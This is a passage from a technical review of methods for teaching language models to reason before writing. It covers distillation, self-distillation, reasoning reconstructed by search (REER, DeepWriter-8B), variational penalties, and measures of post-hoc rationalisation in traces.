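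On-policy distillation helps the student get closer to the teacher, but the teacher remains the ceiling because the difference between their distributions disappears only when the two are equal. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher needs abilities the student's training hasn't already covered. A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the teacher has such abilities.

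### When the teacher is the same model

A model can also act as its own teacher if the teacher copy has information that the student copy lacks. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the student only the problem. They give the teacher the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher only computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

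They trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems and averaged the models' scores on three competitions. The 1.7B model's average rose from 37.1 to 42.5 after 100 steps, while GRPO reached 37.7 at its best and SFT on the same solutions lowered the average to 35.8. The 4B model's average rose only from 61.2 to 61.4. The paper also reports 63.6 for the 4B model, but this is its highest score at any point in training, and choosing that point by its test score exaggerates the gain.

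In self-distillation, the student is limited by what the same model could do when shown a good output, rather than by another model's ability. This seems like a way to learn from human stories that are better than any model's. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) shows demonstrations to a teacher whose weights slowly follow the student's.

But the student has to write without the reference, so it can learn only what the prompt lets it predict. Suppose the references for the Hiro prompt use four plots equally often, and the teacher gives the plot in the reference it is shown a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The student best matches the teacher across all four references by averaging these probabilities, which gives each plot (0.97 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.25. It can learn what the good stories have in common, but gets no help in choosing between them.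 *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) found that even in reasoning problems, the teacher's probabilities at the same point in the student's attempt differed substantially depending on which valid reference it was shown.

There is also a close connection to likelihood rewards. If showing the model a reference changed its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires, the token rewards A_n over a whole trace would add up to

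log π(y* | x, z) − log π(y* | x)

This is the log-probability reward with a baseline subtracted. Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, but the identity suggests that self-distillation on stories could likewise discourage the student from committing to a plot.

Other side effects have appeared in mathematics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that students began to cite a reference solution they couldn't see and, because of the teacher, rechecked uncertain steps less often. Adjusting the teacher's internal activations returned both behaviors to the original model's level and improved accuracy. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) attributes some declines in reasoning performance to the student expressing less uncertainty.

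A controlled experiment supports that explanation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on 800 of their own correct traces, written without expressions of uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. That is a drop from four correct answers to two out of 30, but other models also got worse.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the teacher and student often differed most on stylistic words, such as reasoning connectives, so they capped how much any one word could contribute to training. This difficulty would matter more for fiction, where such a cap might remove some of what the student should learn.

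### Cost and access

Filtering teacher traces for correctness can take a lot of computation. If a teacher solves a problem with probability Z, a developer needs 1/Z attempts on average to get one correct trace. At Z = 0.05 that is 20 attempts, and with a limit of 16, 44% of such problems end up with no correct trace. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrote traces from a teacher that had seen the answer. For two 4B students, this kept 95.0% of the accuracy of filtering with 35.9% of the estimated computation. For stories, the computation depends on how selective the developer is, since keeping the best of four requires generating all four.

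On-policy methods can use much less computation than reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues sampled one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, where GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning with roughly a tenth of the computation.

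Access may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because ordinary distillation needs the teacher's full traces. Guha and colleagues credit models whose traces were visible to users, including QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, with making open distillation projects possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the company showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary can leave out the false starts and corrections that the student is supposed to learn.

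On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that proprietary models often don't provide these, and that models from different families divide text into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Self-distillation avoids both problems. Ordinary distillation can use open models, some of which are now strong. *CoTranslator* used traces by DeepSeek-V4-Pro from an Nvidia dataset and tested Kimi-K3 as a second teacher.

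A provider's terms can forbid training on outputs that any customer can see, so a developer should check the terms, or an open model's licence, before sampling thousands of traces. Gudibande and colleagues say the possible motives for imitating a proprietary model range from benign to illegal, and list launching a competing service as one of them.

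## Reconstructing the reasoning behind a good output by search

In distillation, the teacher writes both the trace and the story. A model can also write a trace for someone else's story by reading the prompt and the finished story, then describing a line of thought that could lead from one to the other. A student trained on such examples imitates the model's planning and the author's prose, so its stories could become better than any the model could write. The trace is the weak point, because the author's real planning is lost and a model that has read the ending can easily invent reasons for it.

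### Working backwards from an answer

The idea predates today's reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it answer thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt and asked for a new trace, a step they call rationalisation. They then removed these hints, fine-tuned the original model on all the successful traces, and repeated the procedure, using the fine-tuned model to generate the next traces.

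Rationalisation provides training examples for questions the model can't yet solve. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model fine-tuned to answer directly. On school mathematics it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, because it added 0.5% of the training problems. Some bad reasoning still passed the answer check. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and some traces simply asserted that the correct option had whatever property the question asked about.

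Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out which traces a model should train on. They treat the trace as a hidden variable between the question and the answer. If the trace settles the answer, the gradient of the answer's log-probability is

∇ log π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x, y) · ∇ log π(z | x)

The model should therefore train on traces drawn from π(z | x, y). Bayes' rule gives this distribution as

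π(z | x, y) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z) / π(y | x)

Given a prompt and a good output, a reasoning trace is probable only if it makes the output likely and the model could plausibly have written the trace from the prompt alone.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps one trace per question in memory. The model writes the first trace with the answer as a hint, then keeps writing new ones without the hint. Each new trace that reaches the right answer replaces the one in memory. On school mathematics and a set of harder reasoning tasks, TRICE usually improved accuracy more than STaR did. Phan and colleagues describe STaR as a biased version of the same calculation that gives too little weight to difficult questions when rationalisation fails.

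TRICE is harder to apply to a story. In the general version of its rule, a new trace replaces the stored one with probability min(1, π(y | x, z_new) / π(y | x, z_old)). A trace written without seeing the story will rarely match its plot, so the stored trace would hardly ever change.

Other work recovers the hidden thoughts behind ordinary text. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Quiet-STaR (2024) as training a model to generate rationales that reduce its uncertainty about upcoming tokens. Ruan and colleagues apply the same view to web pages in their work on latent thoughts.

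### A search guided by perplexity

Wang and colleagues call their method REverse-Engineered Reasoning, or REER. It looks for the trace that makes a good output least surprising:

z* = the trace z with the lowest PPL(y | x, z)

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct first reads the prompt and the reference output, then writes a complete plan in the first person, avoiding past tenses, as if it had not yet started writing the output. The instructions suggest covering points such as the reader, the central idea, the structure and, for longer pieces, an outline.

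The search then improves the plan one segment at a time. Given the prompt, the reference and the rest of the plan, the model writes several replacements for one segment. A program inserts each replacement into the plan and computes the reference's perplexity. The instructions for this step omit the reference, so the model predicts it from only the prompt and the plan. The search keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. The original segment is also a candidate, so the perplexity never rises. The search doesn't change any model's weights.

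The search ends after ten steps or when the perplexity falls to a threshold. Wang and colleagues give this threshold as 0.25, but perplexity can't be below 1. They may mean an average negative log-probability of 0.25, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.28. Even that would be very low. In Meta's experiments with likelihood rewards, untrained models gave reference outputs an average negative log-probability of 1.2 to 1.4, so most searches probably ran for all ten steps.

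Only the wording of the prompts discourages copying. The first prompt has the model declare, "I PROMISE I will NOT copy the solution". The prompt for rewriting a segment gives mixed instructions. The model should compare the segment with the target text and add detail that would align the two better, but if the segment is a draft, it should be "neither too vague nor a direct copy".

The prompts also instruct the model to signal reflection with varied phrases, such as "Hmm, maybe", "Wait no" and "Let me think", but to leave them out of the outline and the end of the trace.

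Models trained on early versions tended to repeat themselves, so two filters remove bad traces. One discards any trace with reflection phrases in its final 10%, since a student model trained on it might learn never to stop thinking. The other measures how often a trace's three most common word sequences recur and discards the most repetitive traces.

### One round on the story of Hiro

Suppose the reference is a 200-token story in which Hiro skips the tutorial and later loses a fight because he never learned to block. The initial plan has one segment on what the user wants, one on the plot and one on the last line. The search is rewriting the plot segment. All the scores are invented.

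| Plot segment | Average log-probability per token | Perplexity of the story |
|---|---|---|
| original: "Hiro rushes through the world and wins a final battle." | −1.20 | 3.32 |
| "Hmm, maybe the battle needs a dragon and a burning castle." | −1.24 | 3.46 |
| "Let me think about pace. Short scenes would feel like a speedrun." | −1.17 | 3.22 |
| "Wait, that's too easy. Maybe whatever he skips should cost him later." | −1.05 | 2.86 |

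The search selects the last candidate, which raises the story's log-probability by 0.15 per token. Over 200 tokens, that makes the story e^30, or about ten trillion, times as probable. The search then moves to the segment on the last line, with the new plot segment in place. If no replacement brings the perplexity below 2.86, the segment on the last line stays as it is.

When the model wrote the winning segment, it had already read the ending and had instructions to use phrases like "Wait, that's", although the segment reads like a writer noticing a weakness and fixing it. Measuring how much of a trace depends on having read the ending requires separate tests.

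### DeepWriter-8B

The resulting dataset, DeepWriting-20K, has 20,000 traces for 16,000 prompts. Literature and the arts account for 48% of it, finance and business for 14%, and science and engineering for 12%. Wang and colleagues added public reasoning traces, mainly on mathematics, code and science, bringing the total to 37,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on this mixture for three passes to make DeepWriter-8B. In early trials, Llama-3.1-8B-Base had learned poorly from the traces, so the published results may not hold for other base models.

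They tested the model on LongBench-Write, which asks for very long texts, on HelloBench's open-ended questions and text continuations, and on WritingBench's six domains. Claude 3.7 graded the outputs for LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o graded those for HelloBench.

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | HelloBench, continuations | WritingBench, average | WritingBench, literature and arts |
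|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2 | 81.4 | 85.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 51.8 | 49.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise DeepWriter-8B's lead of almost 19 points over LongWriter-8B on WritingBench. Qwen3-8B is a more demanding comparison because it is Alibaba's finished version of DeepWriter-8B's base model. DeepWriter-8B scores higher than Qwen3-8B on every measure, but by only 1 to 6 points.

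DeepWriter-8B also scored 20 points higher on WritingBench than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which generated its traces. This is good evidence that a student can outperform the model that generates its traces. The lead can't all be due to REER, though, because the same base model scored 62.6 after training on the public traces alone.

The comparisons with proprietary models are less reliable. Both judges were also among the models compared, and Claude 3.7 ranked first on the two benchmarks it scored. Response length may also have affected the scores. In the paper's charts, responses reach about 5,000 characters for Claude 3.5, about 6,000 for GPT-4o and about 15,000 for DeepWriter-8B. DeepWriter-8B beat both of those models on a benchmark for long texts, where longer responses would help. Wang and colleagues also note that their WritingBench scores don't match published ones, a discrepancy that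 the benchmark's developers acknowledge.

### What the ablations show

In each ablation, Wang and colleagues changed part of the training data and trained the model again.

| Change to the training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | HelloBench, continuations | WritingBench, average | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
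| all REER data removed | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| initial plans used, without search | 83.2 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| no reflection phrases requested | 86.9 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| fewer long traces | 90.3 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| fewer short traces | 89.3 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| literature and everyday-life data removed | 88.8 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |

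Without the search, the model falls slightly below Qwen3-8B on every score, so its advantage over that model depends on the search. It is less clear why the search helps, because it also makes traces longer and more detailed. The students may have benefited from the length, from better reasoning, or from outlines closer to the finished text.

Removing the reflection phrases lowered the literature score by 8.6 points and the average score in the other five domains by only 1.3. The student did learn to use the phrases, since about 64% of the full model's responses contained "wait", compared with about 8% when the synthesis prompts didn't ask for such phrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on the phrases gives the model the flexibility that artistic writing needs.

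The last row is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Removing the literature and everyday-life examples takes away more than half of the REER traces, yet the literature score falls by only 0.8 points. If traces about stories taught the model to plan stories, removing them should have lowered the score much more. Some of the small drops across domains may be noise, since Wang and colleagues report no margins of error, though they read them as a sign that creative data helps with all kinds of writing. Their conclusion that long traces help professional writing while short ones help creative work needs the same caution, since the two ablations on length differ by 0.6 points on WritingBench and 1.9 on continuations.

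None of the paper's ablations, in the main text or the appendices, includes the most important control, which is training on the same outputs without the traces. The ablation that removes all the REER data removes the stories, essays and reports along with their traces. That student had trained on mathematics, code and science, so its poor writing isn't surprising. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with famous authors showed how much fine-tuning on good prose can achieve by itself. The search ablation shows that some traces work better than others, but it doesn't show whether training with traces works better than training without them.

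### How much of the data comes from other models

Wang and colleagues present REER as an alternative to distillation, but about 17,000 of their 37,000 training examples are public reasoning traces distilled from other models. The REER traces also come from a larger model, although it was given the output to explain.

Some of the reference outputs probably come from models too. People wrote the forum stories and the Project Gutenberg books, for which GPT-4o invented the prompts. The other two named sources are WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and LongWriter-6K, a collection of long texts that an automated pipeline generated. The paper doesn't give each source's share of the 20,000 traces. To the extent that WildChat and LongWriter-6K contribute, the student is learning from ChatGPT and similar models, whose abilities limit what those examples can teach. GPT-4o, as a judge,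 might also favour prose that resembles ChatGPT's.

Using other models' outputs doesn't invalidate the method, since someone could run the same search on human writing alone. But the published scores don't show how well that would work.

### Why copying gets the best score

REER's objective has an obvious flaw, because the trace that makes a story least surprising is the story itself. If the plot segment in the example contained the full text, a language model could copy it with near certainty. The average log-probability might rise to −0.05 (a perplexity of 1.05), and that candidate would score better than every real plan.

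The instructions make outright copying unlikely, but the search still favors it. If the model occasionally copies a distinctive sentence from the story into a candidate, that candidate will tend to have the lowest perplexity, so the search will tend to keep it. Over ten steps, such leaks can accumulate even if each one is rare.

The variational bound, a standard tool for models with hidden variables, shows what is missing. Let q(z | x, y) be any way of writing traces with the output in view. Multiplying and dividing each term of Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z) by q, and applying Jensen's inequality as for the log-probability reward, gives

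log π(y | x) ≥ E_q[log π(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ π(z | x))

The first term measures how well the traces predict the output, as REER's perplexity does. The second, which REER leaves out, penalizes traces that the model would be unlikely to write from the prompt alone.

For a single trace, the penalty is log q(z | x, y) − log π(z | x), which measures how much more probable the trace is when the story is given. The next table applies this penalty to three versions of the plot segment, using invented values.

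| Plot segment | Log-probability of the 200-token story | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wins a final battle | −240 | 5 | −245 |
| whatever he skips costs him later | −210 | 20 | −230 |
| full text of the story | −10 | 270 | −280 |

With the penalty, copying the story is the worst choice and the idea about the cost of skipping is still the best. Copying only moves the surprise from the story to the trace. A student trained on copied traces has to compose the whole story while planning and then write it out again.

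TRICE doesn't need an explicit penalty because it samples new traces from π(z | x), so implausible ones rarely appear. REER compares the same likelihoods, but its candidates come from a model that has read the story. Wang and colleagues didn't try adding the penalty to REER, though it would take little computation. The model that scores the story has to read the trace first, and the same pass gives the probability of every token in the trace.

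The bound also suggests that reconstruction has an advantage over likelihood rewards for fiction. In the earlier example with four equally common plots, a log-probability reward gave −3.46 to a policy that committed to a random plot and −1.39 to one that didn't plan. A reconstructed trace always states the plot that the story follows. If the model then follows that plot with probability 0.97, the first term is log 0.97 = −0.03 and the penalty is log 4 = 1.39, for a total of −1.42. Committing to a plot now scores only 0.03 lower than not planning. A student fine-tuned on such traces can learn to choose each plot a quarter of the time and then stick to its choice.

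### Restoring the penalty

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, train a model on both terms of the bound. One model writes traces under two different prompts, one with only the question and one that also contains the reference answer. The second prompt asks for a first-person monologue that never hints at knowing the answer. Each of these answer-conditioned traces earns

R(z) = max(0, log π(y* | x, z) − average of log π(y* | x, z′))

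where the average is over traces z′ that the model wrote without the answer. Lin and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by the answer's length. A trace earns a reward only if it explains the answer better than the model's unaided traces do on average.

The training objective is the sum of these rewards minus the KL term, weighted by R so that the most useful traces count most. Reducing the KL term makes the unaided traces more like the answer-conditioned ones, which passes on the better reasoning, and keeps the answer-conditioned traces close to what the model could write by itself. RAVR also continues to train the model on its unaided traces, because the model won't have the answer in use.

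Lin and colleagues prove that seeing the answer should lead to better traces, because by Bayes' rule, as in TRICE, traces that predict the answer well become more common. In the earlier example of two equally common traces, after which four words had probabilities of 1/16 and 1/128, the average probability would rise from 0.035 to 0.056. The proof assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, which real models don't, but an experiment gives some support. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions it had failed eight times each, it wrote reasoning for more than half of them that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of signs that the model had seen the answer.

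They then trained the same model on two sets of questions and averaged its scores on six benchmarks.

| Training method | General questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with checked answers | 43.46 | 43.32 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 42.44 | 44.26 |
| VeriFree | 40.71 | 41.55 |
| RLPR | 41.94 | 41.97 |
| RAVR | 44.75 | 45.02 |

RAVR did best in both cases, by about a point. Without the reward on answer-conditioned traces, it did worse than GRPO. The evidence for the KL term is mixed, since removing it slightly improved the results on mathematics. Lin and colleagues suggest that in mathematics an answer adds little beyond flagging errors and preventing overthinking, which would leave the two kinds of trace similar even without the KL term.

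A trace can copy far more from a story than from a number or a multiple-choice option, so the penalty should matter more for stories. Nobody has shown this yet, and Lin and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### Reasoning reconstructed by people

People can also reconstruct the reasoning. For *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 Chinese university students, trained them for eight hours, and gave them well-received online texts in 51 genres. For each text, a student wrote a prompt that could have inspired it, then described the decisions that could have led from the prompt to the text, including ideas for revision. Eight specialists in Chinese literature reviewed the results and accepted about 70% at first. The final dataset has 1,665 examples, which average 1,089 characters of reasoning and 2,214 characters of text.

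The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples together with different amounts of general reasoning data, half of it Chinese and half English. Four graduate evaluators blindly compared the models' writing with that of a baseline trained only on 20,000 general examples. The table gives win rates against that baseline.

| General examples added to the 1,665 | Chinese, 204 prompts | English, 353 prompts |
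|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The Chinese result in the last row is well beyond chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 69%. It comes from human readers, which makes it more persuasive than DeepWriter-8B's scores. The texts were about as long as the baseline's, so length doesn't explain the preference. The evaluators described the baseline's paragraphs as fluent but poorly connected, a fault that planning could fix.

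Even so, the experiment has the same limitation as Wang and colleagues' ablations. The baseline never saw the 1,665 texts, so the gain may come from the texts themselves rather than the reasoning about them. *COIG-Writer* attributes the gain to the reasoning without a control that could confirm it.

The paper also concludes that a model needs at least 12 general examples for every creative one. But the number of creative examples was the same in every run, so the result could equally mean that the model needs about 20,000 general examples, whatever the ratio. The English results fit the simpler explanation that a small dataset in one language can damage a model's other abilities. With no general data, the model answered 12% of the English prompts in Chinese. In the last row, the difference from the baseline in English could be due to chance.

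Using human annotators doesn't solve the basic problem of reconstruction, because they too had read the text and hadn't written it. They are also expensive, which is why the dataset is about a twelfth the size of DeepWriting-20K.

### Reconstructing how programmers built a repository

The missing control exists for software. Zeng and colleagues, a group that includes some of REER's researchers, applied the idea to about 300,000 GitHub repositories. A finished repository, like a finished story, omits the planning that produced it. The group had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simulate a team of programmers, in which a main agent plans the project and sub-agents each write one file, reading other files when needed.

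They grounded the simulation in the real code by giving the model the repository's file structure and a map of which files depend on which. Whenever a simulated agent read or wrote a file, a program replaced the invented contents with the real ones, so only the planning was synthetic. A search like REER's then rewrote the agents' thoughts over three rounds. It tried two candidates per step and kept a new version if it lowered the perplexity of the real code.

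Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on 20 billion tokens. The runs shared 88% of these tokens, and the other 12% contained either the raw code, the process reconstructed without search, or the process reconstructed with search.

| Benchmark | Raw code | Process without search | Process with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
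| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| Ruler (long texts), 64,000 tokens | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 66.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| APTBench (software engineering and research) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Reconstruction helps with most of these tasks, though usually by only a point or two. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model trained on the searched process solves four more problems than the one trained on raw code. The comparison is slightly unfair to reconstruction, because including the process makes each repository take about two and a half times as many tokens, so the same token budget covers fewer repositories.

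The search adds less than it did for DeepWriter-8B. It improves four of the seven scores over the unsearched process and lowers the other three, even though it more than doubled the length of the sub-agents' planning and steadily reduced the perplexity of the code. A trace that predicts the output better is therefore not always better to learn from. The two studies differ in task, kind of training and number of search steps, so the weaker result for code doesn't rule out a benefit for writing.

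## Detecting and reducing reasoning made up after the fact

A reconstructed trace can predict its output well and still be poor training data for a student model. One likely reason is that the generator was given the output. It samples traces z from P(z | x, y), conditioned on both the prompt x and the output y, while the student has to sample its own from P(z | x). With access to the output, the generator can produce a trace that justifies the output instead of working towards it, which is post-hoc rationalisation.

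Suppose again that in the reference story Hiro skips the tutorial and later loses a fight because he never learned to block. Here are two invented traces for it:

- Leaking: "Open with Hiro skipping the tutorial, since this sets up the fight he loses when he can't block. The irony of that defeat is what makes the ending work."
- Not leaking: "A speedrunner skips things. What would a god's tutorial teach? Walking, talking to villagers, blocking. If he skips it all, one of them should matter later. Blocking would hurt most, so maybe he loses a fight."

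Both traces contain the plot, but the first starts with the defeat already decided and gives reasons for it, while the second works towards the defeat from the prompt. A student model could learn to write the second, but to write the first it would need to have the ending before working it out.

Real traces can reveal more openly that they were written with the response already in view. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, print fragments of traces written for a question about why football fans imagine players as couples. One trace includes praise for how it "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A better one refers to the earlier conversation and to how the user has narrowed the question.

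A larger student doesn't solve the problem because, as in self-distillation, the student can learn only what it can predict from the prompt. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that this holds whatever the student's capacity. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) takes a more useful rule from robotics, that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see when deployed. By that rule, the idea that a skipped lesson should matter later is safe for Hiro's story, but a sales figure taken from a finished report and presented in a trace as recalled is not. A student trained on many such traces might learn to make figures up.

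### Harm that an answer check can't find

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt to measure how much worse reasoning traces are for training when the model writing them has seen the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers kept only traces with correct final answers and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. They did the same for code, keeping only programs that passed their tests.

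| Benchmark | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The model scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before training on either set of traces, so the first set didn't lower its score and the second lowered it by about 16 points. Checking the final answers can't prevent this drop, because every trace in both sets ends with the correct answer.

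The traces written with the answer were shorter, but the student still scored 95.0 when the others were cut to the same length. The answer's position mattered more. It appeared within the first fifth of the trace in 47.4% of traces when the model had seen it and in 26.6% when it hadn't. Lee and colleagues trained a student on only the 438 traces that gave the answer early, and it scored 64.2. They then deleted the line in each trace that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of the text, and a new student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8.

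Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7. With two more neutral instructions, students scored 93.7 and 94.3. This is encouraging for reconstructing traces, because the model has to be shown the output but the instruction can be changed.

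Across eight models, accuracy fell more in those that showed a larger rise in early answers when they could see the answer (r = 0.96). One model showed no rise and lost only 1.2 points. A developer can therefore check for this rise before training by comparing a small sample of a generator's traces written with and without the answer.

The multiple-choice results also help explain why STaR's rationalisation worked in 2022. STaR gained most on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no penalty, and its model was too weak to solve many problems unaided. When Lee and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-8B, adding traces written with the answer provided for problems the model had failed, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 91.2.

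None of these tests involves a story. Planning a story is more like working through a derivation than picking an option, but a story has no single correct ending, so the size of the penalty could be quite different.

### Three measures of dependence

Stories also have no answer line to look for. Peng and colleagues propose three measures of how much a trace depends on the output that work for long texts.

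**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the output's distinctive vocabulary that appears in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(count of w in z, count of w in y) / Σ idf(w) · count of w in y

The sums run over content words in the output that aren't in the prompt, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. If the story has three such words, "shield", "goblin" and "block", with weights of 3, 3 and 2, and the trace contains only "block", the score is 2/8 = 0.25.

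**Trajectory anchoring** is how much more certain the model becomes about the trace's next token when it can see the output:

A_traj = average over positions t of [H(next token | x, z up to t) − H(next token | x, y, z up to t)]

H is the entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. In practice, Peng and colleagues compute the difference at only five points in each trace.

**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the other direction. It is the fraction of the output's surprisal that the trace removes:

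A_prob = (s(y | x) − s(y | x, z)) / s(y | x), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here s is the average surprisal per token in bits. If a story's average surprisal is 2.0 bits per token given the prompt alone and 1.2 given the prompt and the trace, the score is (2.0 − 1.2) / 2.0 = 0.4.

Peng and colleagues collected 10,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write and repeatedly refine responses. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was then given the responses and wrote traces for them. With no special instruction, these traces had a trajectory score of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for traces written from the prompt alone. The traces written with the responses had a probabilistic score of 0.058, far below the 0.4 in the example.

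### One study's quality is the other's leakage

Wang and colleagues search for the trace that gives the output the lowest perplexity. The output's surprisal without a trace is fixed, so every step that lowers the perplexity raises the third measure, A_prob. Wang and colleagues treat this change as a sign of a better trace, but Peng and colleagues treat it as a sign of leakage. Likelihood rewards also favor traces that raise A_prob.

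The three invented plot segments from the discussion of the variational bound show what each criterion would select. Suppose the 200-token story has a log-probability of −250 without any trace.

| Plot segment | Log-probability of the story | A_prob | Penalty for a trace implausible from the prompt | Log-probability minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wins a final battle | −240 | 0.04 | 5 | −245 |
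| whatever he skips costs him later | −210 | 0.16 | 20 | −230 |
| full text of the story | −10 | 0.96 | 270 | −280 |

The copied story has the lowest perplexity, and the vaguest plan has the lowest A_prob. The useful idea scores best only in the last column, because that column counts both what the trace explains and what the student would have to guess.

A very low A_prob is also bad for training. If the trace doesn't help predict the story that follows, the student model learns to treat its plan and its prose as unrelated. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning should predict the output to some extent, and treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning. But they give no threshold, and the right level must depend on the task.

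Trajectory anchoring comes closer to measuring what the perplexity search leaves out. For a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the drop in entropy and the penalty per token both average to the information the output carries about the next token of the trace. A practical filter could therefore accept a fairly high probabilistic score as long as the trajectory score stays low. Nobody has yet compared such a filter with either measure alone.

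The experimental results don't contradict each other either. DeepWriter-8B did better with traces refined by the perplexity search, and Peng and colleagues' student models did better with a method that lowered A_prob. The two studies started from different traces and changed much else besides perplexity, so the two methods may have moved perplexity towards a middle level from opposite directions.

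*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) combines both considerations in one reward. A teacher model is given the question and the solution and writes an explanation. The reward rises if the explanation makes the solution more probable under the student model, and falls if the explanation contains tokens that are improbable under the student given only the question. This penalty uses the least probable token as well as the average, which matters for leaks because one sentence that gives away the ending barely changes the average over a long trace.

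### Why telling the model to hide the answer doesn't work

The obvious remedy is to give the model an instruction such as "do not reveal the answer until the end". Peng and colleagues call this semantic suppression, and their examples include Wang and colleagues' method, which includes a promise not to copy. They tested one version that repeated the prohibition three times and another that threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

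Both versions slightly reduced the overlap in vocabulary. But trajectory anchoring rose from 0.32 to 0.35, so the traces depended more on the hidden output. Peng and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. They argue that a model that must avoid the answer has to keep checking each token against it.

They present this as a hypothesis and leave tests of it to future work, such as measuring how much the model attends to the answer. A simpler explanation also fits. Someone forbidden to mention the lost fight may still hint at it, and knowing the story makes a hint much easier to predict.

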